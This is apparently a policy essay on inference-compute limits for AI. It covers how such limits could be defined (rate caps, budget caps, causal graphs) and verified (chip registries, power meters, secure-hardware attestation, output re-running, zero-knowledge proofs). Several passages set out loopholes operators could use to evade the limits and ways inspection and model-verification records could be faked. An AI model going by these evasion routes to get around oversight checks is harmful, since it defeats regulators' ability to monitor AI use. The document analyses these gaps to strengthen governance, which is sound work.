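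But the same rule works poorly for ordinary web text, much of which now comes from AI systems. Applied strictly, it would count the training compute of every model whose unedited output appears in a new model's data toward the new model's total. GPT-4 alone would add about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could treat all text that provably existed before some date, say the end of 2021, as human work. Developers would still have to trace the source of everything newer, or accept a standard estimate of the compute behind it.

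Aguirre also isn't consistent about what the rate limit applies to. His chapter *How to not build AGI* refers in one place to an AI system made of connected networks and other software, and in another to the outputs of a model. A table in the appendixes prohibits any model that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s. These definitions give the same rate for a model with one user, but the rates can differ by a factor of millions for a popular model.

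### A million users and a thousand copies

Suppose a million unrelated people use the example model at the same time, and each receives 50 tokens per second. Generating each person's text takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. No answer depends on any other, so under the causal definition each one uses one five-millionth of the limit.

For a model that runs steadily, however, Aguirre suggests using the total speed of the cluster as an approximation. This combines the computation for all users and gives at least 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With five million users, the service would reach the limit even if they were all making ordinary requests, such as asking for recipes.

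Real services are already that large. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, has grown by 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 530 million a second, twice what the example model could produce at the limit. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May, or about 1.2 billion a second.

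The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* criticized an earlier figure of this kind for mostly reflecting computing effort, not real usage, but computing effort is what a compute limit should measure. Nobody outside Google can confidently convert the tokens into FLOP, though, because the totals combine models of different sizes and the company doesn't publish their parameter counts. If the average model were a tenth the size of the example model, Google's API traffic would be at a fifth of the limit.

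The causal definition spares these services, but a workable law would need an exception for small accidental links between requests. Servers process many requests in one batch, and in some mixture-of-experts models, one customer's text can slightly change another's answer when part of the network is overloaded. Under Aguirre's conservative presumption, those two customers' requests would belong to the same graph.

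If a thousand copies work on one problem and a program combines their results, every copy can affect the final answer, so all of them count. Their combined rate is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and in a day they perform about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The definition gives a clear and sensible result, but a provider may not be able to apply it. If the user spreads the copies over a thousand accounts and combines the answers on their own computer, the provider sees the same thing as it would with a thousand unrelated users.

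The definition gives a much stranger result if the thousand copies work alone all day and exchange notes at midnight. Until the exchange, each copy's text depends only on its own work, but one second later it also depends on everything the others did that day. Its output compute rises by 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP in that second, which is 17 times the limit. Averaged over the whole day, the same work comes to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 5,000 times below the limit, so whether the work exceeds the limit depends on the interval over which the regulator measures it.

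So the law would have to fix an averaging period, which Aguirre's definition doesn't do. Without one, an operator could also lower the measured rate by delaying an answer. A system that runs at ten times the limit for 100 seconds would comply if it waited another 900 seconds before releasing the result. With a fixed period of one second, that burst would exceed the limit. Regulators could also spread the midnight jump over the time the copies spent working.

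The most valuable result of a day's search may be very short, such as the one line in a program that contains a security hole. If a regulator treated copies of a model as separate systems whenever they exchanged only a little information, the copies could share that line and still count as separate.

### Answers that people discard and work that computers save

Asking for a thousand answers and keeping the best one uses a thousand times the computation of a single answer. Under the general definition, all of that computation should count, since a better result from any discarded attempt could have changed the person's choice. But under an exception in *Keep the Future Human*, if someone trains several models and uses human judgment to discard many of the trials, the discarded trials don't count toward the training or output compute of the remaining model.

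Aguirre wrote this exception for models. If regulators extended it to answers, 999 of the 1,000 attempts would drop out of the count when a person chose the answer, but all 1,000 would count when a program did, even if both chose the same one. An operator could exploit this by having a program rank the answers and a person click on the top one.

The exception does less harm if people have to read what they reject. At one minute per answer, a person needs about 17 hours to judge a thousand answers and nearly two years, without sleep, to judge a million. The exception also fits Aguirre's purpose, because a process that has to wait for human judgment can't run away at machine speed. The same reasoning applies to his rule that a significant human change ends the causal graph. If a person rewrote the thousand copies' notes every midnight, each day's count might start again from zero, but the group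 would advance only as fast as that person could edit.

Both exceptions are loopholes in a budget cap. A weapons programme has plenty of experts who can read a few hundred candidate designs, and Brown and colleagues found that the right answer often appears among many attempts long before any automatic method can pick it out. A budget cap should therefore count every attempt made for a task, no matter who discards it.

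Reused computation raises a similar question. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the same 100,000-token document. Processing it takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP on the example model. The provider can do this once and cache the intermediate results for reuse, so that each 1,000-token answer takes only another 4 × 10^14 FLOP. Under the causal definition, the full 4 × 10^16 counts toward each answer, so the 10,000 answers add up to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, although the chips performed only about 4 × 10^18.

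Regulators should therefore count saved work in full for a budget cap, but only once for a capacity ceiling or an operator's yearly total. If a budget cap ignored saved work, a user could stop just below the limit, save the notes and continue in a new task. According to Ansari, the large providers already record for each request how many tokens came from a cache and how many the model used for reasoning. Those records cover the provider's own cache, but not notes that a user saved elsewhere and pasted into a new request.

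### Choosing the unit

A model performs about the same number of operations per token whether its parameters are stored in 4 bits or 16, but chips process numbers with fewer bits faster. Nvidia's B200 is rated at roughly 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers. Aguirre equates 1,000 H100 chips with 100 B200s, which is right only if the H100s use 16-bit numbers and the B200s use 4-bit ones. If both used 16-bit numbers, matching 1,000 H100s would take about 450 B200s.Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 45,000 B200s at 16 bits or 11,000 at 4 bits.

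American export controls put different formats on the same scale using *total processing performance*, which *How to Catch a GPU* mentions as an alternative to FLOP/s. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. That is reasonable for comparing chips, but an inference limit based on it would let a 4-bit model write four times as many tokens as a 16-bit one. Models often lose little quality at 4 bits, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with most of their parameters already in such a format. Counting every operation equally is safer. The law should also say "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", as Pistillo and Villalobos do by writing "OP or FLOP", because some 4-bit formats use whole numbers.

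Tokens would be simpler to count than operations, and providers already bill for them. But a limit in tokens would treat a token from a model with 5 billion active parameters the same as one from a model with 200 billion, which would favour the largest models. Regulators could convert tokens into operations if developers told them the number of active parameters, which many keep secret. They would also need a correction for very long texts, where the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token is too low.

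There is also the question of how to combine inference with training. Aguirre adds them, so that 10^18 FLOP of inference disappears next to 10^24 FLOP of training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, which it describes as an imperfect way to approximate capability. With the weight of 0.7 from Ord's rule of thumb, the score would be:

log(training compute) + 0.7 × log(inference compute per answer)

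Under this rule, models trained with less compute may use more for each answer. Suppose the law sets the maximum score so that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may use 10^14 FLOP per answer. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then use about 2.7 × 10^15, and one trained with 10^23 about 7 × 10^16. The 10^24 FLOP model in Ord's example, which uses 10^18 FLOP for one answer, would far exceed its limit. The 0.7 weight is the weak point, because the exchange rate varies between tasks and stops applying once a model reaches its plateau. Any single weight would be too strict for medical questions and too lenient for some mathematics.

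### Limiting a use instead of an object

Ord objects that an inference limit depends on how people use a model. This objection relies on a distinction between dangerous objects, which existing thresholds regulate, and dangerous uses of those objects.

But laws often regulate how things are used. Speed limits restrict how people drive cars that can go much faster. Patients may take many medicines only at the dose a doctor has prescribed. Aguirre gives the example of carriers of explosives or radioactive waste, who are strictly liable for accidents. Ansari draws a parallel with banks, which have to identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

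American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who breaks a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report commits a crime. A law on inference could likewise forbid people to divide a task among accounts or days to stay under the budget. Courts would then judge the user's intent, so the law would not need a perfect technical definition of a task.

The comparison has limits, because these laws can work even when many people break them. A speed limit saves lives even if some drivers ignore it, but a single group that exceeds an inference budget to design a weapon could do enormous harm. Each law also depends on someone who can see the use, such as a police officer or a bank, and nobody can see it when a person runs an open model on their own computer. A provider that can watch has to log what individual people do, which Ansari notes raises sharper privacy problems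 than monitoring a training run.

A capacity ceiling avoids Ord's objection because a cluster of chips is a physical object. A rate cap built into the hardware also avoids it. *How to not build AGI* suggests giving each chip a fixed list of other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster whatever software it ran. But such a rule can't distinguish computation used to write a million recipes from computation used to design one weapon.

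### Which definitions could work

| What the law counts | What it misses | Lawful use it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of all chips joined by fast connections | Slow work, or work spread over several sites | Large public services |
| Tokens or operations per customer account | Users with many accounts, and open models | Customers with many small jobs |
| Every computation that could have affected an answer | Little in principle, but nobody can trace it all | Anyone who relies on caches or AI-written text |
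| Operations for a declared task, including discarded attempts and saved work | Tasks that users split up or don't declare | Long programming and research jobs |

The first of these rules is precise enough to write into a law, and it would have little effect on ordinary users, because a company with unrelated customers could divide its chips into separate clusters, each below the limit. But someone with one large problem to solve could do the same, since, as Ord points out, inference is much easier to spread across different sites than training is. The rule would mainly prevent very large groups of copies from working closely together at high speed, which is a large part of what Aguirre fears.

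Existing limits per account are much tighter than Aguirre's. Ansari reports that one of Anthropic's standard tiers lets a customer send up to 10 million input tokens per minute. Processing that input on the example model would take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 1/1,500 of Aguirre's 10^20. Governments could lower such limits quickly, but a business with thousands of unrelated users would reach them long before one person working patiently on a single problem.

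The full causal definition is closest to what matters because it measures the computation behind an answer. As a legal test it would be too burdensome, because an operator would have to know the history of every file a model reads. A simpler rule based on it could require users to declare a task and providers to count every operation for it, including discarded attempts and work saved from earlier days. This rule would be less exact, and it would depend on honest declarations backed by a ban on splitting tasks.

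Of these rules, only a budget cap could stop the amplified answer in Ord's example, and it would also block long programming tasks. The 10^18 FLOP used for that answer are enough for 2.5 million tokens on the example model. In AISI's tests, the best recent models completed much shorter cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens than with 50 million. If those models are about the size of the example model, a cap at this level would therefore limit a dangerous ability. Regulators could license larger budgets for approved purposes, but finding security holes in one's own software looks almost the same from the outside as finding them in somebody else's.

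## Whether an inference limit could be verified

A law can define an inference limit precisely and still fail because nobody can tell whether operators obey it. The problem is worst between rival countries, since each will want proof that the other keeps to the limit too. An inspector might want to confirm five things, listed here from easiest to hardest:

1. How many AI chips an operator has.
2. How much those chips have computed.
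3. Whether they were training models or running them.
4. Which model produced a given output.
5. How much computation went into one task.

Inspectors can count chips and can tell that a chip is working from physical traces such as its power use. To identify a model, they also need its outputs and a copy of its parameters. To enforce a budget cap on a single task, they need to know which outputs served the same purpose. They can't learn this from the arithmetic, which looks the same whatever the purpose is.

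*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computation an operator declares took place as described, and that the operator did no other large computation. Several of the most sophisticated methods help only with the first task. An inference limit depends at least as much on the second, because proof that an operator ran a thousand permitted requests doesn't show that it ran nothing else.

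### Counting chips

A chip registry records where each AI chip is and who owns it, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors then check a random sample. The concentrated supply chain helps because TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The brief gives the views of independent scientists, not the UN's.

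Sampling works well when many chips are missing. Suppose a registry lists a million chips and 1% of them are missing. Checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 16 are missing, inspectors would have to check about 170,000 for the same chance. MIRI's draft treaty allows at most 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

A registry also doesn't cover chips that were never entered in it. Baker and colleagues expect existing chips to be a challenge, although inspectors could perhaps trace many of them afterwards. Under MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for the others, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

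Counting chips is enough to check a capacity ceiling, and it can sometimes show compliance with a high rate cap too. A company with 50,000 H100s can't break a limit that would take 100,000 of them to reach, so an inspector doesn't need to know what the chips are running.

### Measuring what the chips do

Inspectors could install power meters to find out how much chips have computed, since a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. They would compare the readings with the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: the declared work took longer than it should have, used more power than it needed, or doesn't fit the pattern of power use.

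The main difficulty is converting power into operations. If inspectors believe that 10,000 H100 chips ran for a month at 20% of full speed, they would estimate a total of about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the operator reports 10 trillion tokens from a model with 200 billion active parameters, which accounts for 4 × 10^24. The remaining 1.2 × 10^24 is more than MIRI would allow for an entire training run. But if the chips actually ran at 15% of full speed, which is quite possible, the reported tokens would account for all the computation. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best achievable speed and expected power use among the unsolved research problems.

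Inspectors might also need a sensor for every chip to keep measurement errors fairly small, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

Inspectors could also install network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips and check whether it fits the declared work. Taps reveal more than power meters do, but only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Tapping all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips.

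Network traffic and power use also help to distinguish training from inference. In conventional training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange updates to one set of parameters. Copies of a model that answer separate users don't need to communicate with each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors can verify, now or in the near future, how computing resources are divided between training and inference. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think measurements such as power draw can help to classify a workload, but are too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of training or use. MIRI's draft starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and MIRI hopes to replace some of their visits with secure hardware later.

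Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference because it alternates between generating text and updating parameters. The distinction alone also isn't enough to verify an inference limit, because an inspector who knows that a cluster ran only inference still doesn't know whether it answered a million people's questions or worked on one problem.

### Controls built into chips

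Governments could require chips that restrict or record their own computation, instead of measuring it from outside. *Keep the Future Human* describes several such controls, including a fixed list of permitted connections between chips. If nobody can alter the list, it limits the size of a fast cluster without revealing anything about what the chips are computing.

Another control is a metered licence, which lets a chip perform a set amount of computation before it needs new permission. A licence for 10^20 FLOP would last an H100 at full speed for a little over a day. The authority that issues licences would know the maximum computation each chip could have performed, and could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. But the licence applies to a chip, whereas a budget cap applies to a task that may use many chips, each for a fraction of a second.

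Licensing also gives one party power over another's computers, which rival states are unlikely to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the operator's own country could issue the licences and let foreign inspectors see each renewal but not block it.

Attestation goes further by having the chip sign a statement about what it ran. In outline, it works like this:

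1. When the chip starts, it checks that its system software is an approved version and won't run anything else. This is called secure boot.
2. The software records which model, code and inputs the chip used, and what came out.
3. The chip signs the record with a secret key that its owner can't read.
4. An inspector checks the signature. If anyone has changed the record, the check fails.

Developers have already published a limited version of such certificates. To verify a limit, however, the chip would have to certify all its work, and its owner must not be able to switch the system off or delete certificates. Baker and colleagues outline how permanent secure boot might achieve this. One unsolved problem is how to recognise a model or its data when the operator has disguised them.

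Verification then depends on the security of the chip, and the sources disagree about how secure chips are. Aguirre says that similar features in mobile phones have generally proved quite secure, and that the relevant AI chips already have what a first version needs. Baker and colleagues describe a mixed record at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's secure computing technologies. The comparison with phones is also too favourable, because the attacker here may be a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Chipmakers can't repair most hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

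Experts disagree about how soon verification that rival states could trust might be ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes chips with built-in FLOP caps, acknowledges that some of the mechanisms that need modified hardware are not ready for use.

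### Checking which model ran

To check a provider's claim that a particular model wrote an answer, an inspector could run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the texts. But the texts often differ even when everyone is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order depends on the type of chip and on which other requests the chip is processing. In one experiment, a large Qwen model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose the most probable token.

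*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to allow for the randomness in a model's output. To choose the next token, common software adds a random number to the model's score for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If the provider discloses the seed, the inspector can reproduce the random numbers exactly, leaving only small rounding differences.

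For example, say the inspector's copy of the model gives token A a score of 2.0 and token B a score of 1.9. The seed adds 0.3 to A and 0.1 to B, so A should be chosen, with a total of 2.3 against 2.0. If the provider's text has B at that point, the inspector records a gap of 0.3. Rounding occasionally causes a small gap, but a different model causes larger and more frequent gaps. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from machines known to run the correct model.

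When the provider and the inspector used the same settings, over 98% of tokens matched. With about 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version of itself compressed to 4-bit numbers, which is a much smaller change than using another model. Checking text is also often three to five times as fast as writing it, because the inspector already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest machines used different types of chip. For one Qwen model on mixed hardware, Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to detect a slight increase in sampling randomness.

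An older approach, TOPLOC, doesn't need the seed. The provider sends a compact record of the 128 largest values the model computes in its last layer, and the inspector recalculates them from the text. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect minor changes such as compression. They also built an improved version that detects 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But any method of this kind shows only that the model could have processed the text, so a provider could take text from somewhere else, run the declared model over it and submit a perfect record.

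Commercial customers already have a reason to use such checks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested other companies that offered its Kimi K2 model and found that some handled calls to outside tools in a way that was only 61% to 72% similar to the original. A provider that always runs the wrong model makes the same kind of error in almost every answer, so a small sample is enough to detect the problem.

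Re-running a provider's outputs can confirm which model it used and that its log entries are accurate, but it can't find requests that are missing from the logs or show which requests belong together. An operator may therefore exceed an inference budget and still pass this check. For example, it could divide a huge search into ten thousand ordinary requests, and the declared model would answer each one as claimed.

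With *zero-knowledge proofs*, the inspector would not need a trusted copy or have to trust the provider or its chips. The provider publishes a code committing it to one set of parameters. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those parameters produced the answer, without revealing anything about them. But the proofs take an enormous amount of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. If the model normally writes 50 tokens per second, proving a token takes about 130,000 times as long as writing it. At that speed, proving the 10 million tokens in Ord's example of an answer with 10,000 times the usual computation would take more than 800 years.

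Faster methods may have appeared since, but in September 2026 Ansari still found no major provider offering such proofs and judged that they need roughly five to ten more years of research. Even if the proofs were free and instant, they would cover only the computation the provider chose to prove.

### What providers' own records prove

The large AI companies' token counts and rate limits are useful to a regulator, but they don't verify compliance, because the companies being checked write the records themselves and nobody outside can see whether the records are complete. Providers' records of where they process requests have a similar weakness. Ansari notes that they show the region to which a request was sent but don't confirm which chips handled it.

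Ansari's study shows a wide gap between counting and verifying. It rates 20 tools for governing inference on a four-step readiness scale, based mainly on public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon. For 15 of the tools, at least one major provider already has the basic technology in commercial use. Two more could be ready within about three years, two need longer research, and one is speculative.

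The 15 include token counts, customer identification, rate limits and the power to suspend an account. Ansari's scheme classes four of them as verification tools, but none of the four measures computation. They sign a model's calls to other software, report test results, log the sources of an answer or display the model's reasoning. The tools that could independently support a provider's figures are attestation by secure hardware, signed certificates for each output and zero-knowledge proofs, but all three are among the five that aren't ready. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support a form of secure computing, but none of the four companies offers it through the services that run their models.

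A tool rated highly for readiness might not stop a determined opponent, so Ansari also rated every tool against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of resources with four roles (developing, running, using or modifying a model). Thirteen of the 20 tools are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, and three are adequate against the most capable users. Against a state that runs the model itself, 17 are inadequate and three offer partial protection.

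Including rate limits among those three seems generous. Ansari's reason is that even a state would have to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. But a state that wants to solve one problem doesn't need that scale, and it sets its own limits when it runs its own chips.

These ratings are all Ansari's own judgments. A second person independently checked the readiness of seven tools chosen at random, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on two. The usual statistic for agreement beyond chance is 0.74 if small disagreements count for less and 0.53 if they count in full, but neither figure is very reliable with only seven tools. According to the study, one of its ratings is also probably too favourable. That rating treats capability reports as adequate against people who modify a model, although those people could decline to run the tests or submit a different model.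 None of this affects the result for states much, since most of the tools depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

### Why training is easier to inspect

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A thousand H100s running for two months at a fifth of full speed perform about 10^24 FLOP, so MIRI's training cap is at the bottom of the range these methods are meant to cover. Producing the answer in Ord's example takes a millionth as much computation.

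This matters because all measurements have some error. If inspectors can account for 99% of the computation on a cluster of 1,000 H100s, the other 1% is equivalent to ten chips. At a fifth of full speed, ten chips would need about 16 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they could complete the answer in Ord's example in eight minutes. So inspectors whose measurements are good enough to enforce a training cap at this site would miss nearly any breach of an inference budget.

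The verification advantage of a training cap shrinks at larger sites. One percent of a 100,000-chip cluster is a thousand chips, which could reach MIRI's cap in two months. Enforcing a low training cap therefore also requires precise measurements or a rule that keeps clusters small.

Other features of training also help inspectors. A large training run has usually needed many chips close together with very fast connections, and such sites are hard to hide. Training also involves many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start without any new technology, and they are among the few methods that can reveal what a computation was for. But a heavy inference task may involve only a handful of trusted people, and Baker and colleagues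 doubt that these methods would work reliably in that case. Training runs may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Distributed training has narrowed part of this difference. Newer algorithms let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so a training run no longer has to take place at one site. Ansari even says that the computation and traffic at each site can then look unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues agree that the growing success of these methods makes it harder to find training by inspecting suspicious buildings.

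However, spreading out a run doesn't reduce the total computation. Ten sites with 100 chips each still need two months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and probably longer, because slower connections delay the run. Chip registries and whistleblowers can therefore still expose a distributed run, as Baker and colleagues point out. Even if distributed training works well, it still takes far more chips and time than a computation-heavy answer, which may need only a few chips for a few hours.

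Inference is easier to check than training in one respect. An inspector can re-run a single answer within seconds and learn which model produced it. To confirm how a developer trained a model, the inspector has to repeat selected parts of a run that lasted months and guard against made-up records of the rest.

### Privacy

The more an inspector wants to know about inference, the more private information the check involves. A chip count reveals little about anyone's requests, and power meters show when a company is busy. Re-running an answer requires the user's prompt, and grouping requests into tasks requires examining what each user has been working on. Ansari compares this kind of monitoring to the surveillance of communications and notes that it is unclear how much of it privacy laws would allow.

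Privacy practices already conflict with verification. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and approved customers can have it store nothing. An inspector who arrived after three months would have no text to check. A law could require providers to keep everything for a year, but they would then hold large stores of medical questions, legal problems and company secrets that somebody might steal.

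Confidential computing can reduce the conflict. The inspector and the provider agree on a program that runs on the provider's private data and returns only the result, such as whether a sample of 1,000 answers passed. The provider doesn't see the inspector's test questions, and the inspector doesn't see the customers' text. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried something similar with Anthropic for safety tests, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that some states could probably break this protection.

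Rival countries could instead build a small data centre together. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and guard the computers, and that the inspected side control the building and everything that leaves it. The inspectors could then trust the result, and the inspected side could make sure the inspectors took nothing else away.

These arrangements suit questions with a fixed answer, such as whether the declared model wrote a text. Deciding whether two requests belong to the same task takes judgment. A program could make that decision inside the protected computer, but both sides would have to accept its mistakes. A wrongly accused user would also struggle to challenge a decision based on evidence that no one is allowed to read.

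Verification also affects customers' countries. A customer, the provider, its data centre and the supplier of its chips may all be in different countries, and each government may claim the right to inspect the customer's request or to keep it secret.

### Openly released models

Open models are the easiest to identify because anyone can download a trusted copy. Customers can already use one to check whether a company that offers an open Llama model really runs it. They ask for the most probable token each time, so they don't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several providers. But open models are also the hardest to limit, because people who run them on their own computers have no provider that an inspector could check.

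People can also modify an open model to remove any training its developer gave it to refuse dangerous requests. Limits enforced by a separate service would still apply, but only if people kept using the service. Volunteer networks such as Petals add a further complication because they divide one model among computers with different owners, so no single computer handles a complete request.

For open models, that leaves controls on hardware. Chips that run only licensed work could limit any model, whoever owns it, but introducing them would not affect chips already in use. Extending such controls to gaming cards and home computers would mean inspecting a vast number of private machines. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale use from their scope, partly to prevent government overreach, though they acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale use.

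The developer of a future closed model could encrypt its parameters so that only monitored chips could decrypt them, and those chips would record every use. Baker and colleagues think this might allow inspectors to verify even small uses of a frontier model. The method would require secure chips that don't yet exist, and it would fail if a single copy of the parameters leaked.

### Which limits an inspector could check

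| Kind of limit | Evidence | Could it be checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on an operator's chips | Registry, inspections | Now, except for chips that nobody has registered |
| High rate cap on a connected cluster | Number of chips and their connections | Now, with inspectors on site; remote checks need research |
| Operator's total computation over a year | Power and network data, logs, re-run samples | Roughly now; precise checks need research |
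| Quota for each customer account | Provider's logs | Only with trust in the provider |
| Budget for one task | Declared tasks, logs, whistleblowers | Only with trust in the provider and the user |

"Now" means that the methods need no new invention, though countries may not have them in place yet. Inspectors would also need permission to enter data centres, which is a political question. For checks between rival countries, Baker and colleagues would combine several independent methods, so that a weakness in one doesn't defeat the whole system. A government can more easily check a company under its own laws, because courts can demand the company's records and punish it for falsifying them.

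In that domestic setting, regulators could make a budget cap partly enforceable by requiring the few companies that run the strongest closed models to log every request, having auditors re-run a random sample, and comparing the logged total with the number of chips and their power use. This would make it risky for a provider to falsify its logs on a large scale. Users could still divide a task among several providers, so the regulator would also have to compare customers across companies, which would further reduce privacy. If a state runs a model on its own chips, no independent party would supply the logs or the declared tasks. Other countries would have to rely on chip counts, measurements and intelligence, none of which can reliably reveal a single answer that used a large amount of computation.
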